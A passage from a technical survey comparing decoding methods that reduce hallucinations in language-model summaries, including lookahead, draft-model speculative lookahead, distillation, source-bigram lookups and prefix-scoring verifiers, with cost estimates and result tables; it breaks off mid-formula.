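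Summary length probably explains much of the gap between the two studies that measured time. Wan and colleagues used a generator trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries. If such a summary has about 25 tokens, full completion needs at least 13 times as many sequential steps as greedy decoding. The measured time ratio was only 7.7, perhaps because both times include fixed steps such as processing the article. Harary and colleagues asked their generator for a concise summary, and one of their published examples for an XSum article has four sentences.

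In the paper's results, ordinary decoding took 11% longer on CNN/DM than on XSum, while decoding with lookahead took 39% longer. We would expect this if lookahead's computation grows faster than the length of the summary, although the articles in the two datasets also differ.

The system that Wan and colleagues asked people to rate may also have been slower than the figure of 3.00 seconds suggests. They timed lookahead in an experiment on training a faster model. DAE flagged 52.5% of the summaries in that experiment as containing errors, compared with 50.0% in the main experiments, so the timed version may have used lighter settings. For the main experiments, they report running times of 33 hours on XSum and around 70 hours on CNN/DM, roughly 16 and 35 times as long as greedy decoding, which took about two hours.

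The Llama generator's timings allow an estimate of how much batching helped. If the summary again has 50 tokens, ordinary decoding took about 35 milliseconds per step. At that speed, 1,275 steps would take 44 seconds, and writing all 22,050 temporary tokens one after another would take almost 13 minutes. The measured time was 114 seconds, so batching seems to have avoided most of the extra time, but not all of it. Some extra time may have remained because six candidates per beam is only an average. The limit was 20, so a single step could require up to 60 continuations.

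These multiples can vary considerably with the software. *Context-aware decoding*, for example, compares the generator's predictions with and without the source document, which takes two passes per token and should at most roughly double the time. *CoCoLex* (2025), a study of legal text generation, found that it took 1.71 and 1.75 times as long per token as ordinary decoding on two datasets. Harary and colleagues found that the same method took 13.3 seconds on XSum and 20.0 on CNN/DM, which is 7.6 and 10.4 times as long as ordinary decoding. Both studies used an Nvidia A100. Harary and colleagues measured time per summary rather than per token, but differences in length are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Their lookahead program may have been similarly inefficient, in which case a better one would lower the ratios of 66 and 82.

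Time per summary also differs from total processor time. At the reported speeds, writing 2,500 lookahead summaries for each dataset one at a time would take about 190 hours. Yet Harary and colleagues estimate that generating the summaries for all their experiments took about 45 hours on one processor. They may have timed summaries individually but produced most of them in batches. If so, the lookahead figures measure how long one user would wait, and the processor time per summary was much lower.

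Lookahead requires so much computation that researchers have limited their experiments. Wan and colleagues could not combine beam search with continuations from sampling or a second beam search because this took too much computation. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues tried only greedy continuations when they used GPT-2, without further training, to write sentences from given words. Limited resources also led Sridhar and Visser to evaluate just 820 articles from each dataset. Harary and colleagues tested their own method on generators with up to 8 billion parameters, but lookahead only on the smallest. Without lookahead, the largest generator took 5.30 seconds per XSum summary. If lookahead multiplied that time by 66, as it did for the smallest generator, each summary would take nearly six minutes.

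## Making the lookahead itself cheaper

Lookahead is slow mainly because the large model generates every continuation one token at a time. Researchers have tried using a smaller model to generate them, using lookahead only to prepare training data, shortening the continuations, and replacing them with a lookup in the source. Each approach saves time but loses some of the benefit or generality.

### A small model writes the continuations

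The decoder discards the continuations, so they don't have to be as good as the final text. Nakshatri and colleagues therefore generate them with a *draft model*, a much smaller model with the same vocabulary. In this *approximate lookahead*, the large model still proposes three candidates at each step, and a verifier, which they call a reward function, scores the continuations.

The speedup depends on how much faster the draft model is, which parameter counts predict poorly. OPT-125M has about a hundredth of the parameters of OPT-13B and takes 8% as long per token. Qwen1.5-0.5B has a fourteenth of the parameters of Qwen1.5-7B but still takes at least 34% as long. With windows of three tokens, approximate lookahead was 5.4 times as fast as ordinary lookahead for the OPT pair and 2.5 times as fast for the Qwen pair.

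The number of temporary tokens stays the same, which matters if the continuations must run to the end. With unlimited parallel processing, the 50-token summary in the earlier example needs 1,275 sequential steps, and the draft model could do 1,225 of them. At Qwen's ratio, the total would equal about 465 large-model steps, or nine times as many as ordinary decoding. At OPT's ratio, it would equal about 145, or three times as many.

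### Keeping part of the draft

Nakshatri and colleagues' full method, *speculative lookahead*, also puts some of the draft model's text into the output. It builds on *speculative decoding*, which speeds up generation by having a draft model write several tokens and the large model check them in one pass, keeping those it would have written anyway.

Suppose that a sentence must contain "dog", "run" and "field", and that the generator has not written anything yet. With the settings that Nakshatri and colleagues chose for Qwen, one round could go like this:

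1. The draft model writes three tokens, "The dog runs".
2. The large model reads them in one pass, which yields its own likeliest token at each position: "The", "dog" and "is". The first two match, so the acceptance score is 2/3.
3. The reward function scores the accepted part, "The dog". It contains one of the three required words, so the reward is 1/3.
4. Both scores are above their thresholds of 0.3, so the decoder adds "The dog" to the output and starts the next round from there.

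The round takes about as long as two passes of the large model (3 × 0.34 + 1) and produces two tokens. Ordinary lookahead would need about 18 passes. Speculative decoding would also have added "is", because the large model chose it. This method leaves it out because the reward function has not scored it.

If the large model would have begun with "A", it accepts nothing from the draft and writes "A" itself. The draft model then adds a three-token continuation, and the decoder keeps "A" if the reward for the extended text is high enough. Otherwise, the decoder uses approximate lookahead to choose one token.

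The large model may also accept a draft that has a low reward, such as "There is a". In that case, following the large model's probabilities is not leading to the required words, so the decoder goes straight to approximate lookahead.

The paper describes the decoder as discarding such a draft, but in the pseudocode the decoder keeps the accepted tokens and adds a new one after them. The difference hardly matters for required words, because "There is a" can still lead to "dog". In a summary, however, if both models preferred "Jeremy", the pseudocode would leave the wrong name in place despite its low score.

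The table gives the results for the smallest draft model in each family. The percentages are sentences that contain every required word, or replies that a safety classifier judged harmless. The multiples are speed-ups over ordinary lookahead:

| Large model and draft model | Task | Greedy | Ordinary lookahead | Approximate lookahead | Speculative lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13B and 125M | Required words | 60.8% | 93.1% | 81.7% (5.4×) | 79.8% (5.5×) |
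| OPT, 13B and 125M | Harmless replies | 80.3% | 91.8% | 89.7% (7.2×) | 87.9% (12.2×) |
| Bloomz, 7.1B and 560M | Required words | 88.3% | 96.4% | 92.3% (2.5×) | 92.5% (3.5×) |
| Bloomz, 7.1B and 560M | Harmless replies | 72.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% (2.8×) | 82.2% (3.2×) |
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 0.5B | Required words | 85.7% | 96.2% | 94.3% (2.5×) | 93.0% (3.0×) |
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 0.5B | Harmless replies | 91.8% | 97.2% | 97.3% (2.4×) | 95.6% (5.4×) |

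Speculative lookahead kept 52% to 70% of ordinary lookahead's improvement over greedy decoding. The largest loss was on required words with OPT, where success fell from 93.1% to 79.8%. Nakshatri and colleagues chose each pair's settings from the ten fastest combinations, so slower settings might have lost less. In tests with Bloomz, raising the reward threshold led more sentences to meet the requirements but slowed generation. Raising the acceptance threshold didn't improve quality.

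The reported speed-up ranges from 2.2 to 12.15 times. The lower figure matches the smallest speed-up for approximate lookahead, while the smallest for the full method is 2.96. A larger draft model can be faster overall. On harmless replies, Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter draft model gave a speed-up of 6.25, compared with 5.4 for the smaller one, because the method needed fewer passes of both the draft model and the main model.

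All these figures are estimates based on the number of passes, weighted by each model's speed, rather than measured running times. If ordinary lookahead ran its three continuations in parallel, Qwen's threefold speed-up on required words would shrink to about 1.3 times, unless speculative lookahead also ran continuations in parallel. Nakshatri and colleagues leave batching to future work.

### Whether draft models help with facts

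Neither task tests factual accuracy, so the method's value for preventing hallucinations is an inference. The main difficulty is that the reward function scores the accepted tokens without a continuation. It can count required words in a fragment, but a faithfulness verifier would have to score an unfinished sentence, and Wan and colleagues found little or no benefit from doing that. Drafting to the end of the sentence would not solve this, because the verifier would still score only the tokens before the first one the large model rejects.

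Approximate lookahead avoids that problem if the draft model completes the text. But a small model probably makes more factual errors than a large one, so a correct name would more often get a low score because of a later mistake. An entailment model would also add running time that is not counted in these speed-ups.

More direct evidence comes from *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026), which uses a draft model for faithfulness but does not score continuations. It pairs Qwen3-14B with a draft model of 1.7 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and Hu trained the draft model to follow the source, using about 36,000 examples, each with one faithful and one unfaithful answer. Many of the unfaithful answers contained planted errors, such as a swapped name or a changed number.

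At each step of the large model's writing, the method multiplies the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities by the draft model's certainty. If the product is below 0.5, speculative decoding continues as usual. Otherwise, the decoder raises the large model's logits for tokens that the draft model considers likely, at most to the draft model's values. Suppose the large model gives "Jeremy" a logit of 2.0 and "Nicky" 1.6, while the draft model gives "Nicky" 3.0. At full strength, the correction raises "Nicky" to 3.0 and leaves "Jeremy" at 2.0.

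On XSum, this raised AlignScore, the learned faithfulness metric, from 72.9 to 87.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, and generation took 15% less time than with the large model alone. Llama-3.1-70B scored 87.5 but took about five times as long. The correction is essential, because ordinary speculative decoding made almost no difference in a test where the source contradicted what the large model had memorised. The large model alone gave the faithful answer's tokens an average probability of 18.7%, compared with 18.9% under ordinary speculative decoding and 62.5% with the correction.

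Chen and colleagues also report a speed-up of 2.48 times, but on a different test of 200 examples. These examples were held out from training, but they came from a dataset that had supplied a third of the draft model's training data. The summarisation results do not include the trained draft model alone, so it is unclear how much the 14-billion-parameter model adds. The approach looks promising for faithfulness, but most of the checking ability comes from training the small model in advance.

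### Looking ahead only during training

Wan and colleagues train the generator itself through *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns from the output of a *teacher*. Their teacher is a summariser that uses lookahead. The student is the same size and learns to produce similar summaries with greedy decoding.

The teacher first writes a summary of every training article. The student then learns from two summaries of each article, the original human-written reference and the teacher's version:

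loss = L(reference) + λ · L(teacher's summary)

L is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the student gives the words of that summary a higher probability. Wan and colleagues set λ to 1, so both summaries count equally. Copying the teacher's probabilities, as the student does in many forms of distillation, would not work here because lookahead changes which token the decoder picks but not the generator's probabilities.

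The results on XSum were:

| Model | Summaries flagged by DAE | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 65.35% | 36.16 | 0.39 |
| Teacher, beam search with lookahead | 52.50% | 35.91 | 3.00 |
| Student, greedy decoding | 58.02% | 36.52 | 0.49 |

ROUGE-L measures word overlap between a generated summary and the reference summary, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The student achieved 57% of the teacher's reduction in DAE errors in about a sixth of the time, with no loss of overlap. It also kept 56% of the gain on BS-Fact and 62% on QuestEval, which is based on answering questions about the text. On FactCC, the teacher and student both scored slightly below the ordinary model.

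Preparing the student takes considerable computation. On eight processors, the teacher took about 10 hours to write the training summaries and training the student took another 5, for a total of about 120 processor-hours. If a summary with lookahead takes one processor 3 seconds, distillation saves computation only after roughly 170,000 summaries.

Since the student can also use the slower decoding methods, it can become the teacher for another round. Wan and colleagues tested this with re-ranking instead of lookahead. In each round, a new student learned from the current model's re-ranked summaries. All the students used greedy decoding:

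| | DAE errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original re-ranking teacher | 56.33% | 36.46 |
| Student after round 1 | 58.78% | 36.59 |
| Round 2 | 54.01% | 35.95 |
| Round 3 | 50.66% | 35.09 |
| Round 4 | 47.83% | 34.32 |
| Round 5 | 45.85% | 33.60 |

The second student had fewer DAE errors than the original teacher, and the third had fewer than the lookahead teacher in the previous table. But overlap with the references fell in every round after the first. Some of this drop is expected, since over 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain hallucinations, which a more faithful summary would not reproduce. The students may also have copied more from the article or left out important content. Wan and colleagues did not have people rate the distilled models, and the metrics alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

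Distillation also removes the check on individual summaries. If the student wrongly writes "Jeremy", no verifier compares the name with the article. The student has only learned to make such errors less often on articles like those in its training data, and other kinds of documents may require new training.

### When a short continuation is enough

Shortening the continuations saves computation without any training. This worked for Lu and colleagues, but their score depends only on a required word's highest probability at any position. If the probability of "snow" is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40 at the three positions after "winter", the score is log 0.40, and later positions cannot lower it.

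A longer window can even make this score less useful, because the maximum can only stay the same or rise as the window grows. In a long enough window, "snow" may also become likely at some point after "summer", which would make the two candidates harder to tell apart.

Faithfulness scores are different because a longer continuation can turn a faithful text into an unfaithful one. After "Former goalkeeper Nicky", a three-token window might contain "opened a school", which is faithful so far. The next words could be "on Monday", which the article supports, or "in New York", which it does not. A window can also end at "opened a", before there is a complete claim to check.

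The harmless-reply task falls in between. Harmlessness is a property of the whole reply, but windows of five tokens were enough to raise OPT's share of harmless replies from 80.3% to 91.8%. A reply's opening words often indicate how the rest will go. In one published example, a user asks about dumping toxic waste, including dead bodies. Greedy decoding with Bloomz produces "Yes, that's right", while lookahead chooses a reply that begins with "No" and directs the user to city hall. A summary's opening words are a much weaker guide to whether a date or place near the end will be correct.

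For fact-checking, the natural compromise is to end the lookahead at the end of the current clause or sentence, so that the verifier has a complete claim to check. This would save little computation on XSum's one-sentence summaries but a lot on longer texts.

### Looking up word pairs in the source

Some methods drop the continuation and look for matching text in the source instead. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) uses *bigrams*, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. Its name stands for "bigram lookahead promotion", though it generates no text ahead. Iyer and Caragea considered full lookahead infeasible for models with billions of parameters, but Liu and colleagues had already run it on one with about 3 billion.

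Before writing begins, the program stores, for each token in the article, all the tokens that directly follow it within a sentence. At each step after the first, it looks up the last token written and adds a constant α to the logit of every token stored for it. It skips this when the model's most likely next token would end the summary, so that the bonus does not make summaries longer. A lookup takes almost no time compared with a pass of the generator.

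Suppose the article contains "opened a school on Monday" and the summary has reached "opened a school on". The generator gives "Tuesday" a logit of 2.0 and "Monday" 1.6. Iyer and Caragea set α to 3 for Llama 3.1, which raises the logit of "Monday" to 4.6, so "Monday" goes from two-thirds as likely as "Tuesday" to over 13 times as likely. They used 4 for Mistral Nemo and 6 for Gemma 2.

The lookup fails when the summary paraphrases the article. If the article says that Nicky "kept goal", the word "goalkeeper" is not in the table, so the lookup cannot help the generator choose between "Nicky" and "Jeremy" after it. The lookup also ignores meaning. If the article mentions "on Monday" and "on Friday", both days get the same bonus. If the article contains "Malaga beat Atletico" and "Atletico beat Barcelona", the lookup could favour every step of "Malaga beat Barcelona", since both of its word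 pairs appear in the source.

Iyer and Caragea tested the method on three news datasets and one of scientific papers. It changed the most likely token at about 7% to 15% of steps. On CNN/DM, Llama's score for word-pair overlap with the reference summaries rose from 17.0 to 18.1. Single-word overlap fell slightly for all three models when they summarized full scientific papers. These scores measure similarity to a reference rather than faithfulness, and news summaries that reuse the article's wording tend to score well.

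The evidence on faithfulness comes from human raters, who compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama. They found the version with the bonus more faithful in nine pairs (18%), less faithful in four (8%) and no different in the other 37 (74%). Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but if the method had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about one time in four. The raters found the two versions equally readable in every pair.

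The summaries also became less original. On CNN/DM, some words in the reference summaries do not occur in the article. Llama's summaries contained 4.0% of these words without the bonus and 2.0% with it. This drop may be acceptable for news, but it makes the method less suitable for summaries that should rephrase their source heavily.

A stricter lookup can guarantee exact quotation. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals exactly. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The decoder then allows only tokens that continue an unbroken passage of the retrieved documents, or a closing bracket. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, giving them zero probability.

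The decoder checks the whole quotation against the source, not just its last two tokens, so it could not produce "Malaga beat Barcelona" inside brackets unless that phrase appeared in a document. Without such a constraint, models often produce made-up quotations. Signé and colleagues found that under 40% of quotations in technical fields were exact with existing methods that mix free text and quotation. Nearly all quotations from their own method were exact, but it scored lower on fluency metrics.

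The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. If a manual gives different tightening limits for two doors, the model can still copy the front door's limit exactly into a sentence about the rear door.

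## Judging the unfinished text instead of its future

Harary and colleagues trained a verifier, MiniTruePrefixes, to judge a fragment such as "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" as it stands, which removes the need for lookahead's continuations. They first had to define what it means for an unfinished sentence to follow from an article.

### What a prefix could still become

They define a prefix as following from the source if some sensible completion of it would. "Former goalkeeper Nicky opened" passes because adding "a school on Monday" would make it a faithful sentence. A prefix fails if it contains a detail the source does not support. Without this condition, "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" could pass, because adding "does not appear in the article" would make it a true sentence.

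A lookahead score depends instead on what this particular generator is likely to write next. Suppose that after "opened a school" it continues with "on Tuesday" 80% of the time and with the correct "on Monday" only 20% of the time. If the verifier gives a fully supported sentence 1 and any other sentence 0, a prefix could get these scores:

| Prefix | Greedy continuation | Average over continuations | Best continuation |
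|---|---|---|---|
| Former goalkeeper Nicky opened a school | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Former goalkeeper Jeremy opened a school | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lookahead with one greedy continuation does not distinguish the sound prefix from the false one, but averaging over many continuations separates them slightly. Prefix entailment corresponds to the last column, except that the verifier estimates the answer directly instead of searching for the best continuation.

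Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that a prefix should be scored by its best possible continuation rather than by the average. In their example, prefix A leads with equal probability to the best possible answer, worth 6, or to a bad one, worth −6. Prefix B always leads to a decent answer worth 4. A decoder that compares averages chooses B, because A averages 0, and can then no longer reach the best answer. They also object that the average depends on the generator's habits, which the score is meant to improve on.

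This argument holds only if the verifier keeps checking. After A, it can steer the generator towards the answer worth 6, just as it can reject "Tuesday" when the generator reaches that word. If the decoder stopped checking after A, the expected result would be 0, and B would have been the better choice. The decoder's candidates must also include the good continuation, because the verifier cannot choose "Monday" if it is not among them.

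Research on mathematical reasoning allows a rough comparison of the two targets. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of solutions by completing each one eight times. "Hard" labels marked a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer, while "soft" labels recorded the share that did. Verifiers trained on either kind were equally good at locating errors, with an F1 score of 40.2. The researchers suspected that noise was hiding a difference, and when they kept only the solutions for which another language model agreed on where the error was, hard labels worked substantially better.

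### Earlier verifiers for unfinished text

The idea of scoring a prefix with a small model is older than its use for checking facts. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained classifiers to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a certain property, such as a formal tone. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(token | prefix, property) ∝ P(property | prefix + token) × P(token | prefix)

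The decoder multiplies the generator's probability for each of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's prediction, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Yang and Klein trained the classifier by giving every prefix the label of the complete text, so it learned to predict that label before the text was finished. In one example, the generator had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it was too early for "clear", so the decoder chose "pretty" first and ended the line with "That's pretty clear." They tested the method on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a generator trained for the task and none for the original generator.

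This labelling has a drawback for factual errors. If a training summary begins "Former goalkeeper Jeremy", its label also applies to the harmless prefix "Former goalkeeper". The classifier would learn how often such beginnings lead to errors, so it would be forecasting, as lookahead does, instead of judging the words so far.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces the computation this kind of scoring needs. Its verifier processes text strictly from left to right, so it can keep its own key-value cache. With 20 candidates at each of 50 steps, the cache cuts the number of tokens the verifier processes from 25,500 to 1,000 by avoiding reprocessing the generated text for every candidate. The decoder multiplies the verifier's score by a fixed weight and adds the result to the candidate's logit.

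Deng and Raffel used the method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.7% to 0.5% at one of the stronger settings, with some loss of fluency. The verifier had 124 million parameters. By their operation count, running GPT-2 Large with the verifier took 3.4 times as much computation as running it alone, but the verifier added only 3% to the computation for a Llama model with 65 billion parameters.

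A verifier trained on complete texts does not necessarily work on partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that when a verifier learns from pairs of complete texts, one better than the other, the training does not constrain its scores for partial texts, which may be arbitrary. To check facts, the verifier must also compare the partial text with a source document, which detecting an insult does not require.

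### Labelling the point where a text goes wrong

To build their training data, Harary and colleagues took each unfaithful summary and located the first span that the source does not support. They labeled prefixes that end before this span as supported and prefixes that include all of it as unsupported. They left out prefixes that end inside the span, because the annotations do not show at which word the text becomes false. They labeled every prefix of a faithful summary as supported.

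In one of their examples, the article reports that a cardinal from Argentina has become Pope, and the summary calls him the new "Pope of Argentina". This gives the following labels:

| Prefix | Label |
|---|---|
| Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new | supported |
| Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new Pope | left out |
| Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new Pope of | left out |
| Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina | unsupported |
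| Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina, a move | unsupported |

Under the labelling of Yang and Klein, all five would count as unsupported.

Part of the training data came from an existing collection of machine-written summaries that had one label per summary. GPT-4 marked the first errors in them. A verifier trained on this data still missed subtle errors. For example, it accepted the claim that three women were charged with trying to join ISIS, when only one was and the other two faced different terrorism charges.

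The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write summaries with errors of this kind. Some summaries stated a plausible inference as fact, added an emotional interpretation or changed a small detail, such as the size of a parliament from 120 members to 170. Others merged several facts into a false generalisation. The additional examples raised F1 from 44.7 to 47.6 on a test set of errors that language models had made on their own.

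MiniTruePrefixes is a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its input is the article followed by the prefix, and it predicts "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported. The probability of "1" is the score. Harary and colleagues first trained the model on complete texts to produce MiniTrue. They then trained only MiniTrue's last layer on prefixes, because retraining every layer gave worse results. Like Deng and Raffel's verifier, MiniTruePrefixes processes text from left to right and can reuse its cache.

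### How well the verifier finds errors

The researchers tested the verifier on two sets of prefixes based on human annotations. In SummEditsPrefixes, a language model had made small changes to faithful news summaries, such as swapping a name, and half of the prefixes are unsupported. RAGTruthPrefixes contains naturally occurring errors, and only about 8% of its prefixes are unsupported. They compared the verifier with MiniCheck, a leading entailment model of similar size. The table gives F1 for finding unsupported prefixes. Its first row, calculated from the share of unsupported prefixes, shows what a verifier would score by flagging everything:

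| Verifier | SummEditsPrefixes | RAGTruthPrefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every prefix | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| MiniTrue, trained on complete texts | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The score of 78.1 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the gain on RAGTruthPrefixes is more convincing. RAGTruthPrefixes is also closer to the verifier's job, since most of the prefixes it checks during generation should be sound. In one case, only MiniTruePrefixes caught a prefix that wrongly called an arrested man "a US Army veteran". He had enlisted, but the army ended his enlistment before basic training.

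The verifier performs worst in the first third of a sentence, where its F1 is only 27.0 and an early check would be most useful. A name like "Jeremy" often appears in that part of the sentence.

To find out why the verifier fails, Harary and colleagues examined 30 errors it had missed and 30 false alarms, all from RAGTruthPrefixes. Ten of the missed errors shared so many words or structures with the article that the overlap may have misled the verifier. It missed another 16 even though the input was clear. Among the false alarms, 13 prefixes could only be inferred from the article and four paraphrased it. The prefix was too short or ambiguous in only one missed error and four false alarms.

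The researchers conclude that the verifier mostly makes the same mistakes as ordinary entailment models and that incomplete text is not the main problem. But the test set leaves out prefixes that end inside an error, such as "the new Pope of", which are probably the most ambiguous. A decoder has to choose the next word after those prefixes too.

### Penalising unsupported tokens

During generation, the decoder considers the candidates that top-p sampling would keep at p = 0.9, up to a maximum of 20 for each partial summary in the Llama experiments. The verifier scores the prefix with each candidate added. If this score, p, is below 0.5, the decoder changes the candidate's logit:

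new logit = old logit + λ · log(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the change is always a penalty. Harary and colleagues set its strength, λ, to 5. With the logits from the earlier goalkeeper example and invented verifier scores, the calculation is:

| Candidate | Old logit | Verifier's score | Penalty | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
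| Jeremy | 2.0 | 0.2 | −6.93 | −4.93 | 51% | 0.1% |
| Nicky | 1.6 | 0.9 | none | 1.60 | 35% | 99.3% |
| Roy | 0.7 | 0.3 | −4.24 | −3.54 | 14% | 0.6% |

For "Jeremy", the penalty is 5 × log(0.2 / 0.8) = −6.93, which divides its weight relative to "Nicky" by 1,024. A score of 0.4 would divide the weight by about eight, and a score of 0.49 would hardly change it. Doubtful words can therefore still be chosen if the generator gives them a high enough probability.

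The rule gives little guidance after an error has entered the text. Once a summary begins "Former goalkeeper Jeremy", the rule counts every longer prefix as unsupported, whether the next word is "Monday" or "Tuesday". If all candidates receive the same penalty, the penalty cancels out when the decoder converts logits to probabilities. The generator then chooses much as it would without a verifier, unless the verifier happens to score the worse word lower.

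### Why a bonus for well-supported words does harm

Harary and colleagues first tried a formula that also rewarded candidates with scores above 0.5, but it visibly damaged the summaries and reduced their overlap with the references. This is probably because the verifier's scores would outweigh the generator's probabilities on almost every word, including choices that only affect grammar, style or relevance. With λ at 5, a candidate with a score of 0.99 would gain 23 points and one with 0.90 would gain 11. Both are well supported, but the difference would multiply the relative weight of the first by 161,051.

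The researchers later varied the threshold below which the formula applies. The table gives the share of summary sentences that a larger entailment model classified as supported, and ROUGE-L, the measure of overlap with reference summaries:

| Threshold | XSum, supported | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DM, supported | CNN/DM, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 13.58 | 80.7% | 16.93 |
| 0.7 | 60.2% | 12.99 | 69.9% | 15.78 |
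| 0.9 | 55.3% | 12.11 | 66.7% | 15.02 |
| 1.0 | 79.4% | 12.08 | 87.9% | 15.99 |

The results at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 are probably poor because the rule adjusts only candidates that score below the threshold. At 0.9, a candidate with a score of 0.89 gains over 10 points while one with 0.95 gains nothing, so the decoder promotes moderately supported words over better supported ones. At 1.0 the formula applies to every candidate, which removes this distortion and gives the highest faithfulness in the table.

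Rewarding supported words made the summaries more faithful but worse in other respects. A verifier that only checks support does not penalize copying or empty statements. The researchers chose 0.5 because it gave the most faithful summaries without reducing overlap with the references.

### A comparison without a verifier

Harary and colleagues compared their method with lookahead and with context-aware decoding, which uses no verifier. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed context-aware decoding for generators that rely too much on what they memorised in training. At each step, the decoder combines the generator's logits with and without the source document:

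new logit = (1 + α) · logit with the source − α · logit without the source

For summaries, Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose "Jeremy" has a logit of 2.0 with the article and 2.4 without it, perhaps because a goalkeeper of that name is famous. "Nicky" has 1.6 with the article and 0.2 without it. The new logits are 1.8 for "Jeremy" and 2.3 for "Nicky", so the correct name, "Nicky", now has the higher logit.

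This works best when the source contradicts the generator's memory. One test used documents in which a random name had replaced the correct answer, and a faithful model should give the replacement. With the method, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters did so 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. But the method measures only how much the document changes a word's probability. If the article also mentions a defender called Roy, "Roy" may get the same boost as "Nicky" even where it would be wrong.

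### Results for the summaries

The table shows the share of supported sentences and the time per summary for Llama generators of three sizes. The verifier was the one-billion-parameter MiniTruePrefixes in every row marked "prefix check":

| Generator and method | XSum, supported | CNN/DM, supported | XSum, seconds | CNN/DM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ordinary decoding | 66.7% | 71.7% | 1.74 | 1.93 |
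| 1 billion, lookahead | 70.9% | 75.9% | 114.1 | 158.9 |
| 1 billion, context-aware decoding | 70.1% | 75.5% | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 billion, prefix check | 74.8% | 79.2% | 4.84 | 5.67 |
| 3 billion, ordinary decoding | 76.2% | 80.1% | 3.10 | 4.46 |
| 3 billion, prefix check | 82.4% | 85.8% | 5.43 | 7.18 |
| 8 billion, ordinary decoding | 81.5% | 87.9% | 5.30 | 6.76 |
| 8 billion, prefix check | 87.0% | 90.8% | 7.23 | 9.20 |

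With the smallest generator, checking the prefix improved faithfulness about twice as much as lookahead and was on average 25.8 times as fast. The absolute gains shrank from around 8 points to between 3 and 5.5 as the generator grew, but larger generators make fewer errors to begin with. The relative reduction in the share of unsupported sentences was 24% to 30% at every size.

The method also worked when the generators were OLMo models, which split text into tokens differently from the verifier. The share of unsupported sentences fell by about a quarter with the one-billion-parameter model and by 16% to 20% with the seven-billion-parameter model.

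GPT-4.1 also rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the prefix check had a smaller advantage in these ratings. On XSum, the smallest generator averaged 2.53 with ordinary decoding, 3.03 with lookahead, 3.05 with context-aware decoding and 3.13 with the prefix check. For the largest generator on CNN/DM, the rating rose only from 3.87 to 3.90, which is within the margin of error. The study has no human ratings of the finished summaries.

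The comparison with context-aware decoding is not quite even. Harary and colleagues used a beam of three for their own method, but for context-aware decoding they sampled each word at random, as its designers had. Wan and colleagues found that sampling alone makes summaries less faithful. Harary and colleagues also tested only the original version of context-aware decoding. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) lists several later variants, including AdaCAD, which adapts the correction to conflicts between the source and the model's memory.

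Another experiment helps explain the advantage over lookahead. The smallest generator reached 72.4% on XSum when MiniTrue, the verifier trained on complete texts, scored unfinished summaries, compared with 70.9% when lookahead used MiniTrue to score completed ones. This fits the researchers' view that errors in the continuation make lookahead scores noisy, although the two methods also differ in how they combine the verifier's score with the generator's probabilities.

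Training the verifier on prefixes mattered most for the largest generator. On XSum, that generator's share of supported sentences fell from 81.5% to 79.7% with MiniTrue as the verifier, but rose to 87.0% with MiniTruePrefixes. A strong generator makes more correct choices, so a weak verifier has more chances to replace a correct choice with a wrong one.

Overlap with the reference summaries changed little. For the smallest generator, it rose from 18.9 to 19.8 on CNN/DM and fell from 14.4 to 13.6 on XSum, where many references contain hallucinations. An automatic measure of fluency stayed about the same. The researchers did not measure how much the summaries copied from the article, which would have been useful because the verifier sometimes wrongly flags paraphrases and inferences. Penalties for those could push the generator towards the article's own wording.

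One published example shows the benefit and limits of the prefix check. An article reports that a footballer called Pidgeley, who "had been playing" for Leatherhead, could soon make a debut for Forest Green and has made 260 appearances for nine clubs. The ordinary summary says that Pidgeley currently plays for Forest Green, which the researchers count as a hallucination. The summary with the prefix check omits this claim, but it still calls Pidgeley a "Leatherhead player" and reports "over 260 league appearances", although neither "over" nor "league" is in the article.

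### The number of operations and the time they take

If N(generator) and N(verifier) are the numbers of parameters and M is the number of candidates, then at two operations per parameter for each token, one step for one partial summary takes about

2 · N(generator) + 2 · N(verifier) × M

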